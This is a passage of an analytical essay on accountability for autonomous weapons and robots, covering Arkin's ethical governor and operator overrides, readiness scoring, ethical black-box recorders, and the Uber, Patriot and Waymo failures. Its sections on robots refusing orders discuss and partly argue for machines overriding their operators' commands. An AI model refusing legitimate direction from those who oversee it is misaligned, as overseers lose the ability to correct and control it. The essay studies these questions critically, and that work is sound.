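- C stands for "Jus ad Bellum assurance". Jus ad bellum is the body of rules on when a state may go to war, but the paper's own list of ethical concerns gives more attention to the effect on the population afterwards.
- D means that the weapon can help a soldier with difficult choices, such as what to do about an armed child.

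A weapon scored 2A for reliability would therefore do better than the law requires and also try to spare civilians. Exceeding a legal minimum by a given percentage is harder to define, since the lawfulness of an attack is not usually a matter of degree.

The score depends on how ethically difficult the mission is, what the weapon's design and test records suggest it can do, and how it behaves in many simulated versions of the mission. The paper's example is again the convoy beside the hospital. The paper doesn't give a formula for combining these factors, or a score for any weapon.

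*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) gives a fuller account of this kind of scoring. It breaks the same five principles down into 135 things that a simulator can measure. The team, which includes researchers from the ASIMOV contractor Kitware, tried the method on a drone that searches an area and reports objects such as a mobile radar, but does not attack them.

Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100. For spotting a vehicle, the difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the easiest of these conditions sets the figure. A drone that finds a vehicle from a great height on a clear day gets little credit for the height. To pass, it might have to detect the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is in view. The basic calculation is:

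score = the lowest difficulty among the tests passed

confidence = tests passed ÷ tests taken

Diller and colleagues also award up to four extra points for beating a pass mark, but their worked example leaves these out:

| | Test of difficulty 30 | Test of difficulty 50 | Test of difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Second run | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
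| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

In the second run, the machine fails the easiest test and its score rises from 30 to 50. Diller and colleagues point this out and rely on the lower confidence figure to reveal the failure. A commander who saw only the score would think the machine had improved.

The vehicle example also shows that a lot can depend on what "ethical" means. Rain and fog make a vehicle harder to see, so the drone might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. But they don't make it harder to decide whether an attack would be right once the drone has recognised the bus.

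Diller and colleagues hope that such measurements will help to hold people to account for misusing autonomous systems. The measurements could help if a commander sent a drone into much thicker fog than it had handled in testing, but they are less helpful if the commander stayed within the tested conditions and the drone still led to a farmer's death. The fault might then lie with the lawyer who set the legal minimum, the tester who chose the scenarios or the person who decided how difficult to rate fog.

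Arkin and colleagues want readiness levels to give testers, commanders and operators "justified confidence" in a weapon, but in their paper on the levels they don't say which of these people would be accountable for a failure. A good score could even make it harder to hold a commander responsible, because relying on an official test is usually reasonable.

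## How an operator overrides the robot and what is recorded

Once a mission is under way, the governor's verdict on an attack comes down to a single variable, permission-to-fire. When it is true the robot's weapons can fire, and when it is false they can't. The governor normally sets it, and an override reverses whatever the governor has set. Arkin and colleagues express this with exclusive OR, written ⊕, a logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

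final permission = governor's setting ⊕ operator's override

Their table lists the four possible combinations. The last column here adds who made the decision in each.

| Row | Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final permission | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False (hold fire) | False (none) | False (cannot fire) | The governor, applying rules that people wrote. The operator lets the refusal stand. |
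| 2 | False (hold fire) | True | True (can fire) | The operator, with a second person who authorises the override. |
| 3 | True (may fire) | False (none) | True (can fire) | The governor, applying an obligation that the operator accepted before the mission. Nobody gives a fresh order. |
| 4 | True (may fire) | True | False (cannot fire) | The operator alone. |

Row 2 is a positive override and row 4 is a negative one. In rows 1 and 3 the operator does nothing, and whether that counts as a decision depends partly on whether they had time to act. In the case of the old map, the shelling of the village continues in row 1, even though that row looks harmless.

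### Two people to fire, one to stop

A positive override is deliberately slow. The advisor shows the operator every prohibition the attack would break, the reasons for expecting a violation and any expert opinions on similar cases. The operator can ask for more detail, including the laws of war themselves, and must tick each prohibition to confirm they understand it before the software lifts it. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also authorise the override with a separate code. The system then logs the override and immediately notifies lawyers in the US military and international authorities.

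The group adapted the two-person requirement from an existing safety rule for unmanned weapons. The robot must receive two valid messages, in the right order, from two different authorised sources, and neither message may originate on the platform that launches the robot. A software fault on that platform therefore shouldn't result in an authorised attack.

A negative override needs none of this. One person can give it from the console, and it takes effect at once. Arkin compared it to "a big red button" in *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM. The advisor still displays the obligations the operator is neglecting, but the operator doesn't have to read them first.

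The difference exists because a wrong order to fire can kill people, which nobody can undo. The operator can withdraw a wrong order to stop, and usually the only loss is a target that the robot may find again. This reasoning is weaker for defensive weapons, such as a ship's missile defences, because the crew may die before anyone can reverse a mistaken stop.

Two codes also don't guarantee two independent judgments. The superior may know only what the operator has told them, or may be the person who wanted the attack. And sometimes nobody can reach the second person. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a care robot that must consult a remote supervisor before giving a patient any medicine. The patient wakes in severe pain, the painkiller would be harmless, and the wireless connection is down. Scheutz suggests that a human carer might decide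 whether to give the painkiller based on how bad the pain was and whether they could justify breaking the rule afterwards. The two-key rule doesn't allow such a decision, because the robot doesn't fire without the second code.

The warnings are also incomplete, because they cover only the prohibitions that an attack would break and, where relevant, the absence of any obligation to fire. They don't cover refusals made because the governor isn't certain enough about the target or because the attack would do too much harm. An operator who wants to override one of those refusals needs different information, such as that the robot is only 0.90 certain that the target is a combatant.

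### The two-trigger warning

When the operator already has direct control of the weapons, Arkin and colleagues still want the software to keep checking the constraints, and they recommend a "two-trigger" pull. If the attack would violate a constraint, the first pull only displays a short warning that names the violation. A second pull fires the weapon and confirms that the operator accepts responsibility.

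This takes much less time than the full procedure and would alert an operator who hadn't noticed the cemetery. Its value depends on how often the warning appears and how often it is right. If an old map triggers it on every second attack, operators will probably learn to pull twice without reading the warning. The second pull would then resemble the reflexive button-pressing that the US delegation described at the United Nations, and it would be poor evidence that the operator had accepted anything.

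### An extension of the soldier

Arkin and colleagues claim that a positive override turns the robot into an extension of the soldier, and so leaves the operators with all the responsibility. This claim depends on who has direct authority over lethal force. When the operator insists on firing, that authority passes from the robot to a person.

Respondents to the project's online survey drew a similar distinction. Arkin reported that they blamed a robot's designer 31% less for mistakes by a robot acting as an extension than for mistakes by an autonomous robot. They still blamed the designer to some extent, which seems right. An operator who orders the shot at the cemetery decides to attack, but the robot may still have picked out the target, chosen the weapon and calculated where to aim. If it drops a 500-pound bomb where a missile would have been enough, the operator is responsible for ordering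 the attack, but the people who designed the weapon selection also influenced the size of the explosion.

### Walzer and the imminent catastrophe

To justify having a positive override at all, the group turn to the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer distinguishes four ways of treating the laws of war:

- People ignore them whenever doing so seems useful.
- People let them erode gradually, as their own cause comes to seem more urgent and the enemy's rights less important.
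- People obey them strictly, whatever the consequences.
- People override them, but only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe".

Arkin and colleagues want the robot to obey strictly. They might allow the exception for catastrophes, but only if humans alone can invoke it and several people in the chain of command confirm it. Walzer holds that the victims' rights remain in force even when someone overrides them, so the soldier or statesman who does so must bear the guilt, even if there was no real choice. This fits the design's emphasis on warning people first and making them accept responsibility.

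Walzer's argument supports a much narrower override than the one in the design, because it applies only when an attack would prevent a catastrophe. Bombing a group of fighters at a funeral because it would be militarily useful does not meet that condition. The design requires the operator to acknowledge each violation and find a second person, but neither has to say what catastrophe the attack would prevent.

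The argument also concerns people who know they are breaking a rule, but the operator with the old map thinks the rule doesn't apply because the cemetery has moved. To save the village, this operator must acknowledge a violation they don't believe is happening, and military lawyers will receive a report of it. A command that corrected the map and made the governor recheck the attack would suit this case better and leave the rule in force for real cemeteries.

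Arkin and colleagues generally advise against the positive override and write that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design", so that operators cannot use the robot to break the laws of war. Without row 2, a person could stop the robot but never make it fire against its rules. If the robot wrongly concluded that it was prohibited from firing, the operator could not correct it, and the villagers would depend on the army having another weapon nearby.

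### When "stop" turns into "fire"

Exclusive OR makes the override a single switch that reverses the governor's decision. This causes a problem if the operator leaves the switch on and the decision then changes.

Suppose the robot has permission to attack a convoy and the operator presses stop. A minute later the soldiers in the convoy surrender, so the governor withdraws its own permission. The table shows this sequence, with an alternative design in the last column.

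| Event | Governor's setting | Override switch | Result with exclusive OR | Result with separate commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot identifies the convoy | True | False | Can fire | Can fire |
| The operator presses stop | True | True | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| The soldiers surrender, with stop still on | False | True | **Can fire** | Cannot fire |

In the last line, the governor's output is to hold fire and the operator also wants the robot to hold fire, yet the weapons become available. The inputs are the same as in row 2, which should require two people and a set of warnings, but nobody has asked for a positive override. Whether the robot would shoot depends on whether its controller is still proposing an attack.

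This is an inference from the published table, which doesn't specify how long an override lasts. Arkin and colleagues do not report such a failure. Working software might require the second code whenever the inputs match row 2. It might also switch the override off whenever the governor's setting changes, but then the operator's stop command would lapse without their knowledge, and the robot could fire if the governor later restored its permission.

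A safer design has two commands, "stop" and "permit", and lets "stop" win:

final permission = (governor's setting OR permit) AND NOT stop

While "stop" is on, the robot may not fire, whatever the governor does. "Permit" needs the two-person procedure and should expire after one attack. If the designers leave out positive overrides, as the group suggests they might, the formula simplifies so that the robot may fire only if the governor allows it and nobody has pressed "stop".

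Reversing the whole verdict can also override a prohibition that nobody has considered. Suppose two people override the cemetery rule and a school bus then drives into the target area. A second prohibition now applies, but the governor's setting was already false and stays false, so the weapons remain available and nobody has seen a warning about the bus. The interface that Arkin and colleagues describe lifts prohibitions one at a time, which would avoid this problem if the governor kept checking the others. Their table and their interface therefore seem to describe different kinds of override, and an engineer would have to choose between them.

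If the robot fired on the surrendered soldiers, its log would contain a refusal from the governor, a stop command from the operator and a missile launch. The operator would have done everything right, and the fault would lie with the engineer who chose the logic and perhaps with the tester who never tested the robot with the stop button left on.

### Robots that refuse orders

Arkin and colleagues ask whether an armed robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. Their answer is "an unequivocal yes". They cite a US Air Force publication on international law, which says that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders. Arkin also reported that 59% of people surveyed for the project would let an autonomous robot refuse orders it judged unethical, and that Americans were less likely to agree than other respondents.

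The rule the group cite binds soldiers, not robots. A robot's duty to refuse an unlawful order can only mean that its designers have a duty to build it to refuse, so that the people who give the order can't use the robot to carry it out. As the group acknowledge, a person who issues an unlawful order remains guilty, however the law treats a soldier who obeys it.

The duty is also hard to reconcile with the positive override. A soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners can keep refusing, even if the officer finds someone else to do it, but a robot with a positive override refuses only until two people enter their codes. Its refusal is closer to a formal objection than to a soldier's refusal, though it could still prevent many crimes because it slows people down and leaves evidence.

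Other researchers have built refusal into robots that do everyday tasks. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts a command:

1. Does it know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do the task right now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to obey this person?
5. Would the task violate any normative principle?

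They put the last two into a logical rule, obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ). In words, robot α adopts goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and nothing permits it not to. A supervisor's request normally creates an obligation, but the robot accepts some tasks only from an administrator. In their example, the robot is permitted to decline an action if it is unsafe, meaning that it might harm anyone, including the robot itself.

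Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a surface. A person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that as the reason. When the person repeated the command, the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this and walked at the next command.

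The person got their way by supplying a fact that made an exception to the safety rule. The operator with the old map needs to be able to do the same, and it is less drastic than forcing the robot to act against its rules. But the robot in this case required no evidence beyond the person's word. A weapon that accepted anyone's claim that the cemetery had moved would be easy to deceive, so a correction that permits an attack might need a second person as much as an override does.

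A robot's protest can also lead people to give up an order. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues) reviews experiments in which participants told a robot to knock over towers of drink cans, including a red one that it had apparently just built. The robot protested about the red tower, eventually showed signs of distress, and complied only after three repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot gave in. The effect persisted when the robot didn't look human and when it protested in text. A hidden experimenter was controlling the robot and the order was harmless, so the experiments don't show that protests make people give up the orders they should. An operator might also abandon a justified override.

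The wording of a robot's objection matters too. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos of a robot called Pepper teaching two players a board game. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. The robot answered with a mild question or a blunt rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the request for a hint, and there was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too soft for the request about the wallet. An override screen that uses the same words for a minor breach and a likely war crime may therefore be too harsh for the breach, too mild for the crime, or both.

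A robot that refuses a command can still suggest another way to do the task. In one scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that disobey unsafe commands, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can comply, express concern about the danger, or decline and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response on measures such as safety and trust, and judge who would deserve the blame if something went wrong. Offering a dolly is useful because the supervisor probably wants the crate moved and doesn't care how.

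Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, ask which refusals a person should be able to override. In their scheme the answer depends on the robot's reason:

- If the task is impossible, an override would be pointless.
- If the task endangers other people nearby, the user can't override the refusal, because those people haven't consented to the risk.
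- If it endangers only the user, the user can override.
- If it is illegal, unethical or antisocial, the user can override.
- If it would damage the robot or is merely inefficient, the user can override in an emergency.

The user must show that they have the authority to override the robot and must agree to assume liability. For illegal and unethical tasks, the robot and the user must also discuss the objection. In one example, a passenger who needs to reach a hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn.

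This scheme would be stricter than Arkin's for armed robots. It always checks safety before law, so the danger to the mourners would presumably rule out the attack at the cemetery, however many officers agreed to it. But Slavkovik and colleagues were writing mainly about household, medical and transport robots, and nearly every use of a weapon endangers somebody nearby.

The categories also overlap. U-turns are often illegal because they endanger other drivers. The passenger can insist on a U-turn if the taxi classifies it as illegal, but not if the taxi classifies it as dangerous to others, so whether the passenger can override the taxi depends largely on how an engineer wrote the classification. If the U-turn killed a cyclist, the passenger's agreement to accept liability would not undo the death, and the passenger might not have the money to compensate the cyclist's family.

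### What a record of an override must hold

After a death, the operator may claim that no warning appeared, while the manufacturer insists that one did. To settle such disputes, investigators need a record of the following:

| Question | What the record needs in the cemetery case |
|---|---|
| What did the robot perceive? | The sensor data, the robot's certainty about the targets, and the map it used, with its date |
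| Which rule did it apply? | The cultural-landmark rule in the version then active, and the evidence that made it true |
| What did the operator see? | The exact warning, when it appeared and how long it stayed on the screen |
| What did people command? | Each command, who gave it, and which prohibitions they lifted |
| What did the robot do? | The weapon, the aiming point and the moment of release |
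| When did each thing happen? | Times from clocks that investigators can compare |

Designers are most likely to neglect recording what the operator's screen showed, because a robot can work without storing it. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an operator ignored a warning or never received it. The recorded times matter because a stop command sent one second before a launch leads to a very different conclusion from one sent one second after.

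Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and data about the robot's internal state. Larger aircraft began carrying flight recorders in 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should record the internal state of the robot's ethical governor, so that investigators can work out exactly why it made a wrong decision. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022), researchers built and tested model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

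*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of a robot data recorder into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. The standard includes fields for sensor readings, motor movements, camera images, commands, the robot's replies, and its decisions and the reasons for them. By default, the recorder might store movements every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds. In a sample log, a user overrides the robot twice, by typing "Halt" and later "Run".

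The draft covers much of what an investigation would need, but an override exposes several weaknesses:

- The command field stores the words of a command but not who gave it. The record does name one person as responsible for the robot, who may have been at home at the time.
- Almost all the operational fields are optional, including the one for decisions and reasons. A recorder could meet the draft standard without explaining a single refusal.
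- When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. If a robot keeps running after an accident, it may erase the evidence, unless its designers save the entries around each override separately.
- A checksum, a short code calculated from each entry, helps to detect corrupted data. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic kind, which isn't designed to stop somebody from altering an entry deliberately. The digital signatures that Brutzman and colleagues proposed for naval orders would do that better.
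- At one image every ten seconds, the recorder would keep only two or three pictures from the twenty seconds in which the operator at the cemetery could have stopped the attack.

In the sample log, the "Run" command has the same time as "Halt", although it appears between entries written about eleven and thirteen seconds later. This is presumably a slip, and the neighbouring entries show roughly the right time, but a lawyer could argue about it at length.

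The engineering association IEEE published a standard for event recorders in cars, IEEE 1616, in 2004 and revised it in 2021. The law separately determines what data manufacturers must keep. Winfield and colleagues offered their robot standard in 2022 only as a first draft for comment.

### Who should see the record

Arkin's design and the black box record much of the same data for different purposes. Arkin's design notifies military lawyers immediately of a positive override, and he told *Communications of the ACM* that he hoped this would discourage illegal attacks. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) models its proposals on air accident investigations, which try to find out what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Such investigations are usually separate from any inquiry into blame. In aviation, the information collected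 in major investigations may not be used to punish individuals, which makes staff more likely to be honest because what they say won't end their careers.

An operator who knows that every positive override goes to a lawyer may hesitate to commit a war crime, but may also hesitate to override a robot whose map is out of date. Both effects could be large, and Arkin's group published no figures on either. Keeping all override records from prosecutors would make operators more willing to correct the robot's mistakes, but it would also weaken the deterrent against war crimes and be hard to explain to the family of the dead mourner. It might work better to give the machine's log to both prosecutors and safety investigators, but let only the safety investigators use what the operator tells them in interviews.

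### Robots that give an account of themselves

Someone still has to interpret the log, and recent work explores whether robots could help by answering questions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) divides the process into three phases. The robot first gives information about what it did, the person then questions and challenges it, and finally reaches a judgment and may impose a remedy. The robot has to decide beforehand what to store in case somebody asks.

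A fictional earthquake illustrates the process. A human operator supervises rescue robots from several countries and can override them. One robot is carrying supplies but gives way to another that is rescuing casualties, takes a different route and runs into an obstacle that isn't on its map. Injured people get much worse while they wait. The operator asks why the robot didn't request a new aerial survey. Under its rules, it could do so only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots.

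This conversation would have been useful for the ten-year-old map. The questioning revealed a rule that had seemed reasonable to whoever wrote it but was wrong for an earthquake, and the remedy was a better rule rather than a punishment.

The operator then makes the mistake of ordering the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can survey more often. Several drones stop working a few days later. The operator's supervisor investigates, and the operator has to explain the order, which the drones had obeyed. The supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician and introduces a rule requiring this consultation.

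Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda and have not yet put a robot through such an inquiry. Their proposal also conflicts with the black box, because if a robot chooses what to store and then explains its own behaviour, investigators have nothing independent to compare the explanation with. Winfield and colleagues want a recorder that could help a robot explain itself, but they admit that letting the robot read its own recorder would break the one-way rule. Giving the robot a separate copy of the data would preserve the original for anyone who doubted the robot's answers.

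## When the robot's rules or categories are wrong

The earthquake robot that couldn't request a new aerial survey had a representational deficiency. It obeyed its rule exactly, and injured people waited longer because the rule was wrong. Arkin and colleagues did not divide such faults into kinds, but it is worth doing, because different people are in a position to catch different faults. A hospital delivery robot and an armed sentry can illustrate five kinds:

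- A missing rule. The delivery robot has rules about people, beds and lifts but none about fire alarms, so during a fire it parks in front of the emergency exit. The author of the rules could have caught this, and so could a tester who tried situations that the rules don't mention.
- A rule mistranslated into code. The hospital forbids robots to block doorways, and an engineer encodes this as a ban on stopping within a metre of the centre of a door. Some of the doors are three metres wide. The engineer could have caught the mistake, or the author could have, after seeing what the code did in practice.
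- A right rule fed a wrong category. The robot must give way to patients, but its vision software labels a patient under a blanket as laundry. The people who built and tested the software could have caught this, and so could an operator who saw the patient. The ten-year-old map is a fault of the same kind, for which its supplier may also have to answer.
- A badly set threshold. The robot stops only if it is 99% certain that an obstacle is a person. Whoever chose or approved that figure could have caught it, although a lower figure would mean more needless stops.
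- A right rule in a setting it was not written for. "Anyone moving in this strip at night is an intruder" may be true on a closed border and false beside a refugee camp. The commander who moves the sentry could have caught this, provided the manufacturer had explained where the rule was meant to hold.

Arkin's scheme, in which developers accept responsibility for each constraint, works best for the mistranslated doorway rule, because a particular person wrote the faulty line. It helps less with the sentry, whose rule was correct when its author accepted responsibility for it.

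### Learning and the ethical adaptor

Such faults are easier to catch when people can read the rule. A reviewer can ask why "near a cultural landmark" means 200 metres and not 500. A neural network that has learned to recognise people from millions of images has no written rule to review. If nearly everyone in those images was on a crosswalk, the network may be poor at recognising people elsewhere, and its developers may learn this only when somebody tests for it. Retraining can fix one fault and introduce another. Much of the burden of catching faults therefore moves from the engineer who encodes the rules to the tester and whoever chose the training data.

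Arkin and colleagues tried to keep this problem out of the ethical parts of their robot. They advised against using "subsymbolic" learning there, which stores what is learned as numbers rather than as readable facts and rules. They allowed only one ethical component, the ethical adaptor, to adapt, and only through changes that people could inspect. It could not change the constraints during a mission. Their advice against subsymbolic learning did not cover the perception system, on which all the constraints depended.

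When an attack does more damage than the governor predicted, the adaptor adds this amount to the robot's running total of "guilt":

guilt = a × (σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ − θ)

The four β terms measure friendly casualties, non-combatant casualties, non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allowed. Each σ is a weight, τ comes from operators' criticism, and θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission. The factor a shrinks as the mission becomes more important, so the same mistake adds less guilt.

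In the simulated example that Arkin and colleagues describe, a robot drops a bomb expecting no civilian harm. The bomb kills two non-combatants and badly damages a building. With weights of 1, 50 and 25 for the last three terms, a set at 0.75, no friendly casualties, and τ and θ left out, the sum is:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That is enough to disable the robot's bombs. A second attack, with Hellfire missiles, kills more non-combatants than predicted and brings the total to its maximum of 100, which disables everything else. The group chose all these numbers arbitrarily.

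The two deaths themselves account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. Nearly all the rest comes from exceeding the permitted harm, and if the governor had predicted the same damage and allowed it, the adaptor would have added no points. The adaptor mainly detects faulty damage estimates. It can't identify whether the fault lay in a map, a category or a threshold, and it depends on somebody noticing the harm. In the example, soldiers on the ground discovered the bodies. A robot whose sensors missed two people before the explosion might well miss them afterwards.

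The design also includes a review after the mission that could turn the lessons into new prohibitions, but the group had not built it. An operator can override the adaptor and restore the weapons after accepting responsibility and an external review. However, this rearms a robot that has just shown a fault nobody has yet diagnosed.

Many current robots don't meet all of Arkin's conditions. Vision-language-action models such as Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, use a learned network to turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. If the developer freezes the network before release, the robot meets the condition about timing, because it doesn't learn in the middle of a job. It still fails the condition about inspection, because an update replaces one very large set of numbers with another, and no advisor could list the differences for an operator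 to tick. Developers can add readable rules, as Google DeepMind did in 2024 when it gave the language model in its AutoRT system a "robot constitution", but they can only find out what the model will treat as a breach by testing it.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

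| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
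| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time as she walked steadily across the road. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes.

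The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. The NTSB explained that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no expected destination to people who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her speed that she was crossing, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

The braking rules then added another second of delay. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car swerve or brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

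After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and a second of braking at full permitted strength takes about 16 mph off a car's speed.

Uber relied on the operator to cover these limitations. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone, according to the phone's records, although she told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet. She had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

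Uber had removed two other protections. Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one, according to Fortune (2019). A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

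This case shows four of the five kinds of deficiency. The software lacked a rule for people crossing between crosswalks, and it put Herzberg in the wrong category. Its threshold for emergency braking protected passengers from false alarms but put people in the road at greater risk. The software was also unsuited to its setting, where a brick path in the central reservation looked like a walkway, despite signs telling people to use the crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times without this combination killing anyone, so driving the route was a poor substitute for deliberately testing how the software handled a person crossing there. Uber changed the software afterwards and, as Fortune reported, told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

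The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and weak precautions against their inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

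Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because the Maricopa County office had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

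Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job. But the people who chose to delay the car's braking and to remove the second operator had far longer than six seconds to think about those decisions, and the NTSB criticised both.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US air defence system that can identify and attack aircraft and missiles largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

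On 23 March a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams aboard the Tornado.

A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many models from around the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's challenge, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not get the wider picture from headquarters. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with too little attention to false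 alarms.

A rule that lets a battery defend itself against an incoming missile is reasonable. This one led to the deaths of two allies because the criteria for classifying a target as a missile were too broad, and the people who set them could have narrowed them for Iraq. Commanders could also have delayed using the battery until it had a link to headquarters. The crew made the final decision, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it.

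On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the system reported the missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired anyway. The standby setting had worked like an override that prevented firing, and lifting it let the system fire at a target it had misidentified.

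The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had launched around ten ballistic missiles. A system that misidentified one friendly flight in 20,000 as a missile would cause about two shootdowns. An error rate that is acceptable during a heavy missile attack can be unacceptable when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The US military is not known to have prosecuted anyone for either shootdown.

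### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped for such buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off.

Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

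The software wrongly classified the waiting car as an obstruction, and then ranked the duty to clear the road above the duty to stay put. That ranking was probably wrong before August too, but it did no visible harm until the new predictions triggered it. A wrong ranking is arguably a sixth kind of deficiency. It is hard to catch because each rule makes sense separately, so a tester who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The filing doesn't specify whether the predictor was a learned model, but any update to one part of a robot can expose an old fault in another.

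Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a correction that stopped the cars from prioritizing the obstruction feature. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

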